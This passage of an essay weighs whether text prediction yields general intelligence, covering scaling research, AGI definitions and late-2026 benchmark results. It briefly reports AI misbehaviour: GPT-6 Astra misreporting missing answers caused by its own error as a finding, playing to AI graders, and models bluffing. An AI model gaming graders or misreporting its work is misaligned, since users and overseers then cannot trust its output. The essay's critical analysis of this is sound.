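In November 2025 Sutskever, whose detective novel example is the best-known illustration of the argument from prediction, told Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling was ending. He dated it from 2020 to 2025, between an earlier age of research and a new one "with big computers". He said companies had liked scaling because it was a safe way to turn money into results. But text is finite, and though he was certain that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, he doubted it would transform everything. He was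 most worried that models generalise far worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He would expect a better career for a second student who practises for only 100 hours and does nearly as well.

Sutskever has an interest in this view, since he now runs a company that is betting on new methods against competitors with more computing power. But his point about data can be checked against the Chinchilla formula. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. With that much text, the third term in the formula is still 0.04 nats, and a larger network can't reduce it. The 2024 re-fit gives 0.01. Either amount is small, but it could easily include the loss from failing to predict the tokens that need thought. Developers can repeat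 text, generate more of it or use other kinds of data, but each of these takes them further from the simple recipe.

### Compute and algorithms

One way to compare the contributions of scale and better methods is to measure how much computing power each new method saves. A method that reaches the same loss with half the computing power is worth as much as doubling the computing power. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and token becomes more effective every year. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be from about 5 to 14 months.

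Extended back to 2014, this means better methods contributed a factor of about 22,000, while computing power grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, computing power therefore accounts for a little under two-thirds of the progress. Ho and colleagues also estimated that scale accounted for 60–95% of the reduction in loss between particular pairs of models, and algorithms for 5–40%. The transformer alone contributed a factor of about 7 (range 3 to 46).

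Ho and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed a gain of 22,000 directly. New methods and larger budgets arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate, and the researchers can't tell from the data whether gains came from better algorithms or better text. The study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out everything that turned GPT-3 into an assistant. It also mostly leaves out the floor E, which they couldn't estimate well from their data, although they found that this made little difference to the rate of progress.

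In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by experiment. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most improvements had reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9 because some of their effects overlapped. Even with generous estimates for improvements they couldn't test, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

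They propose that a few changes help more at larger scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced. The transformer's loss fell faster as computing power grew, so its advantage widened. They put that advantage at about 77 times at 2017 computing budgets and, after allowing for how developers then divided computing power between model size and data, 352 times at 2023 budgets. Chinchilla's better balance between size and data added another factor of 3.7. In total they could account for a gain of 3,360 times, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

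This is a long extrapolation, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the result a great deal. If they are roughly right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of clever ideas came from two ideas whose benefits grew with compute. A researcher who tried the transformer only on a small computer would have missed most of its value.

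### Data, reasoning and tools

The benefit of better data is harder to measure, because changing the text also changes what the loss measures. A random sample of the web contains a lot of gossip and advertising, and a model trained on it uses most of its capacity on them. It may eventually learn some mathematics, but only after many things that are more common. If developers put more mathematics into the training text, a much smaller model can learn it. Such a model looks like a breakthrough on mathematical tests, although the network and training method may be the same.

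Gundlach and colleagues report that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while the makers of one carefully filtered dataset claim a factor of ten. They add that newer datasets could have a larger effect, and cite *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, a September 2026 essay by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han.

Microsoft's phi-1 shows how much the choice of training data can matter. It had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 7 billion tokens of filtered code and specially written textbooks and exercises. It solved 51% of a standard set of short programming problems, compared with 34% for StarCoder, which had twelve times as many parameters and was trained on over a hundred times as much data. But GPT-3.5 had written the textbooks, so part of the apparent saving in computing power was work that a larger model had already done.

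Other gains come after pretraining. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with post-training to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Post-training made the smaller model more useful without giving it more knowledge than the larger one. Training models to reason also helps with harder problems, though researchers dispute how much of this ability the models already had. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a mathematics competition, while o1, which writes out long reasoning before answering, solved 74%. Taking o1's most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83% without further training.

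Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that moving from conventional to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some of this gain requires extra compute each time a user asks a question, because the model has to write much more.

Tools can greatly improve a model's performance on some tasks. In *Toolformer* (2023), researchers at Meta taught a model with under 7 billion parameters to call a calculator. It solved 40% of the arithmetic word problems in one collection, while GPT-3 solved 14% without a calculator. A calculator doesn't help a model write a poem, so how much computing power a tool can replace depends on the task.

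### Why the shares don't add up

It is tempting to turn these figures into percentages, but the result depends on the order in which one counts. Suppose a new design is worth a factor of 10 at a small budget and 1,000 at a budget 10,000 times larger. Going from the old design at the small budget to the new one at the large budget is then worth 10,000 × 1,000, or seven factors of ten. Here is how many of the seven each change gets:

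| Order of counting | Credit to the new design | Credit to the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| New design first | 1 of 7 (14%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Larger budget first | 3 of 7 (43%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Average of the two | 2 of 7 (29%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |

The average is called the Shapley value, which Ho and colleagues used. The shares always add up to 100%, but only because this method splits the joint effect evenly. If we instead credit each change with the progress we would lose by removing it, the design gets 43% and the budget 86%, or 129% in total. If we credit each with what it would achieve alone, the design gets 14% and the budget 57%, leaving 29% of the progress credited to neither.

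Measured gains in efficiency also depend on the starting point. Mixture-of-experts models save computing power by using only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, as computing budgets grow, the efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of two.

Most of the other factors interact too. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. A calculator helps only if the model can tell which numbers to multiply. Large models generate training text for small ones, and researchers need a lot of computing power to discover which new methods are worth using. The answer also depends on the test. Judging by GPT-4.5's results, scale explains most of a model's factual knowledge, and training to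 reason explains most of its skill at competition mathematics, though o3-mini's reasoning also depended on first learning to predict text.

Scale alone doesn't explain what current systems can do. GPT-4.5 is about the closest public test of that idea, and within months smaller models with different training beat it at reasoning. But the methods that made the difference, which include the transformer, Chinchilla's balance of size and data, and training by reward, are general and fairly simple. They are not much like the brain modules that Branwen thought DeepMind was looking for, and at least the first two help more as budgets grow. Branwen's definition of the strong scaling hypothesis mentions "all the tasks & data" and doesn't limit training to predicting text. Someone who counts reinforcement learning as one more thing to scale can still hold that hypothesis, but a version limited to next-token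 prediction is much harder to defend.

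## Are systems built on text prediction now generally intelligent?

OpenAI declared that the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had begun when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra was first trained to predict text, so if OpenAI is right, text prediction is at least a good starting point for building general intelligence. But people who agree about what Astra can do still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent, because they use different standards.

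### Breadth, learning and paid work

One standard is breadth. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that can match a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of their thinking. They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from human intelligence tests. It has ten areas, each worth 10% of the total:

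| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Seeing | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A system that handles only text scores zero on seeing and hearing, so even a perfect text predictor could score at most 80%. If its parameters stay fixed during use and it has no other memory, it also scores zero on storing new memories, which lowers the maximum to 70%. By this definition, text prediction alone can't produce AGI.

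In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to adding up the scores because a system could then make up for having no long-term memory with speed. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would instead give GPT-5 a total of zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) penalises uneven scores less severely, but still cuts GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the definition credit for fixing the list of areas in advance, so that a system can't pass by excelling at a few of them. It adds that the definition doesn't require abilities to carry over to new conditions.

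François Chollet, who devised the ARC series of puzzle tests, puts that requirement first. He argued in 2019 that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

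OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI more narrowly, as an AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. He thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition.

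### The case that it has arrived

Agüera y Arcas, who argued that prediction and intelligence are equivalent, was early to argue, with Peter Norvig, that language models were already generally intelligent. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (October 2023) claimed that the most important parts of AGI already existed, and that people would one day recognise the models of the time, despite their flaws, as the first true examples. Its main evidence was the models' generality, since a single model could discuss almost any topic in many languages and attempt tasks its developers had never planned for.

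Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, replied that such announcements had a long history of being wrong. He wrote that Marvin Minsky apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer to solve. This history is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence about the models. GPT-4's 27% is better evidence against the 2023 claim, since a model can discuss every subject and still be far below human level at much of what people do.

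The claim was more plausible by February 2026, when Chen, Belkin and colleagues published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* in *Nature*. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that generally intelligent systems exist "by reasonable standards", if people judge them without certain confusions, unfair comparisons or a bias towards human ways of thinking.

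The answer depends largely on what counts as a fair comparison with people. Nobody is an expert in tax law, animation and number theory, so everyone would fail a test that required expert work in every field. But a person who can't animate can usually learn to in a few years, and remembers the lessons. Comparing only what people and models can do today leaves out this difference in their ability to learn.

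The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) replied that human-level intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the *Nature* title is yes in one sense and no in another. That is a good reason to report scores for separate abilities instead of a single verdict. In a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), one reader thought the familiar objections to human-level AI were no longer convincing, and was more worried about what a system misses if it learns only from prediction and reward, without a body or a life of its own.

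### A proof and some games

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

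No text contained this proof, so the system can't have copied it. In another case, physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, according to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026). These results show that such systems can go far beyond their sources. They are weaker evidence of generality, since a chess program also beats every human at one thing. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to training by reward, because a program can check the answers.

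ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of generality, because it consists of games that the model has never seen. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to try things, work out what the game wants and then plan. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%:

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
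| March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% | not reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the November figures from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and Faisal (2026) also gives the 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how much the same two changes helped an earlier model. The adapted setup seems the fairer comparison with human players, because they remember their recent thoughts. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with only its own notes.

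The games also measure how quickly a player learns. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play them and recorded the median number of actions that successful players needed on each level. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote down each game's mechanics in its own compact notation, recording where objects were and the required order of actions. This is close to what Chollet's standard requires, at least inside a game. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

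### Work that an employer would send back

Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do. In its October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and no model met the staff standard on any task.

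These averages are compatible with failing everything. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 98% | 82% |

A model could therefore go from failing nearly every task to passing most of them without a dramatic change in its average score. The list of tasks also changes. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So the models failed every task partly because Epoch had removed one they could do.

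In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but most would wonder why so many answers were missing.

Results on freelance work are similar and cover more fields. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety describes in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, includes real projects in architecture, animation, data analysis and other areas. Human judges compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the share of projects on which the best AI did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. No individual freelancer would come close to 100% either, because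 few architects, for example, can also do animation. But 16% is low for a system that can supposedly do most paid work.

Models also differ greatly in how often they guess rather than decline to answer. The firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. In the firm's October tests, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A person who bluffed as often as Astra or Opus would be hard to work with, but Argon's result suggests developers can largely fix the problem.

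General intelligence here means the ability to do the whole range of human cognitive tasks at about human level. The systems of late 2026 do not meet that definition, mainly because they fall short on long open-ended work and on remembering what they learn. They no longer fall short on problems just because the problems are unfamiliar. Someone who requires only performance comparable to an ordinary adult's on most written tasks could reasonably say that these systems already qualify.

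### What did text prediction contribute?

None of these systems is only a text predictor. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model to its combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Astra also reasons before it answers, uses tools and takes in images. If it is generally intelligent, that shows text prediction is enough when combined with all of these, but the claim that human-level text prediction implies general intelligence requires it to be enough on its own.

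Failure is just as hard to interpret. The claim that human-level text prediction implies general intelligence is about a predictor whose errors are small where it matters, and nobody knows how far today's models are from that. A failure can also come from a method added to text prediction. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Training by reward can easily teach that habit, whereas pretraining has no grader. Bluffing may have a similar source. Log loss penalises overconfidence, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's confidence on exam questions closely matched how often it was right, but that the match was worse after post-training.

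Still, the failures are some evidence about current predictors, because the additions usually help, and a base model of the same size would probably do worse on Epoch's tasks.

Researchers can switch off some of the additions. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup, though only 35.2% in the standard one. But no setting removes the reinforcement learning it had already been through.

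*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much of a system's performance can come from outside the model. Its ARC-AGI-3 system runs a compressed open model on a single graphics card. The model tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions and saves confirmed and rejected rules in files, which it can read after its context has filled up. Its parameters aren't trained on the test games. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many choices in how it was designed, trained and run, rather than to any single one.

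### Testing base models alone

A cleaner test would give base models the same problems as the finished systems, with prompts of the kind that usually come before good work. The leading companies don't release their base models, so outsiders can't run this test on them.

Most of the evidence comes from exams and mathematics. GPT-4's base model did about as well as the finished model on multiple-choice exams, as the section on scale described. The difference was much larger in 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its open base model by reward without first showing it worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that first-attempt success on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The base model may already have had the ability, since Yue and colleagues found that base models often solve such problems if they get enough attempts.

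Much less is known about long tasks and games, where a base model has an additional handicap. Given the record of a game in progress, it predicts what the player did next, and many players wander around or give up. A failure could therefore mean either that the model can't work out the rules or that the prompt described the wrong sort of player. But if a base model explored an unfamiliar game, worked out the goal and won, that would be strong evidence that text prediction can produce this ability.

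Even base models are becoming a weaker test of what text prediction alone can produce. The web now contains a lot of text written by assistants trained with reinforcement learning, and some developers add reasoning written by other models to the training data. A base model trained on this text can pick up methods found through reinforcement learning. A strict test would need a model of today's size trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and there may not be enough such text.

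### Forecasts that failed, and objections that weren't forecasts

Several sceptics named something that these systems would not be able to do. In January 2022 LeCun told Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. ChatGPT could soon answer such questions. Here are four of these forecasts, including one that ARC Prize made about AI in general:

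| Forecast | What happened | Could the added methods explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: text can't teach a model that objects move with the table | Chatbots trained on text answer correctly | Hardly, because the later training also used text |
| nost, 2021: lower loss will make models sound more like they are reasoning, but little will come of it | AI has proved major theorems | Yes |
| LeCun, 2023: long answers will almost always go wrong | Models complete tasks that take people a week | Yes |
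| ARC Prize, before March 2026: AI will need more actions than people to learn a game | Astra needed fewer on 96% of levels | Yes |

All four failed as forecasts about AI, but only the first failure clearly counts in favour of text prediction.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, which is roughly what Epoch has found so far. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and Astra writes them. He thinks the key question is how reliably it can do this outside of games.

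Other objections don't depend on machines failing at any task. Searle assumed that his room gave perfect answers, and Block's table passes the test by design, so no test score can refute either argument. Nor can scores refute Bender and Koller's premise that meaning connects language to something outside it, although their expectation that people would eventually expose the octopus looks much weaker. The theorems about texts that no compact model can predict apply to Astra as they did to GPT-2.

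Sutton's complaint that language models stop learning once people start using them is different, because it describes how developers build the models now. Frieder's files of confirmed rules work around this limit. They were enough to win at games that take a few hours, but nobody has shown that they would be enough for a job that takes years to learn.
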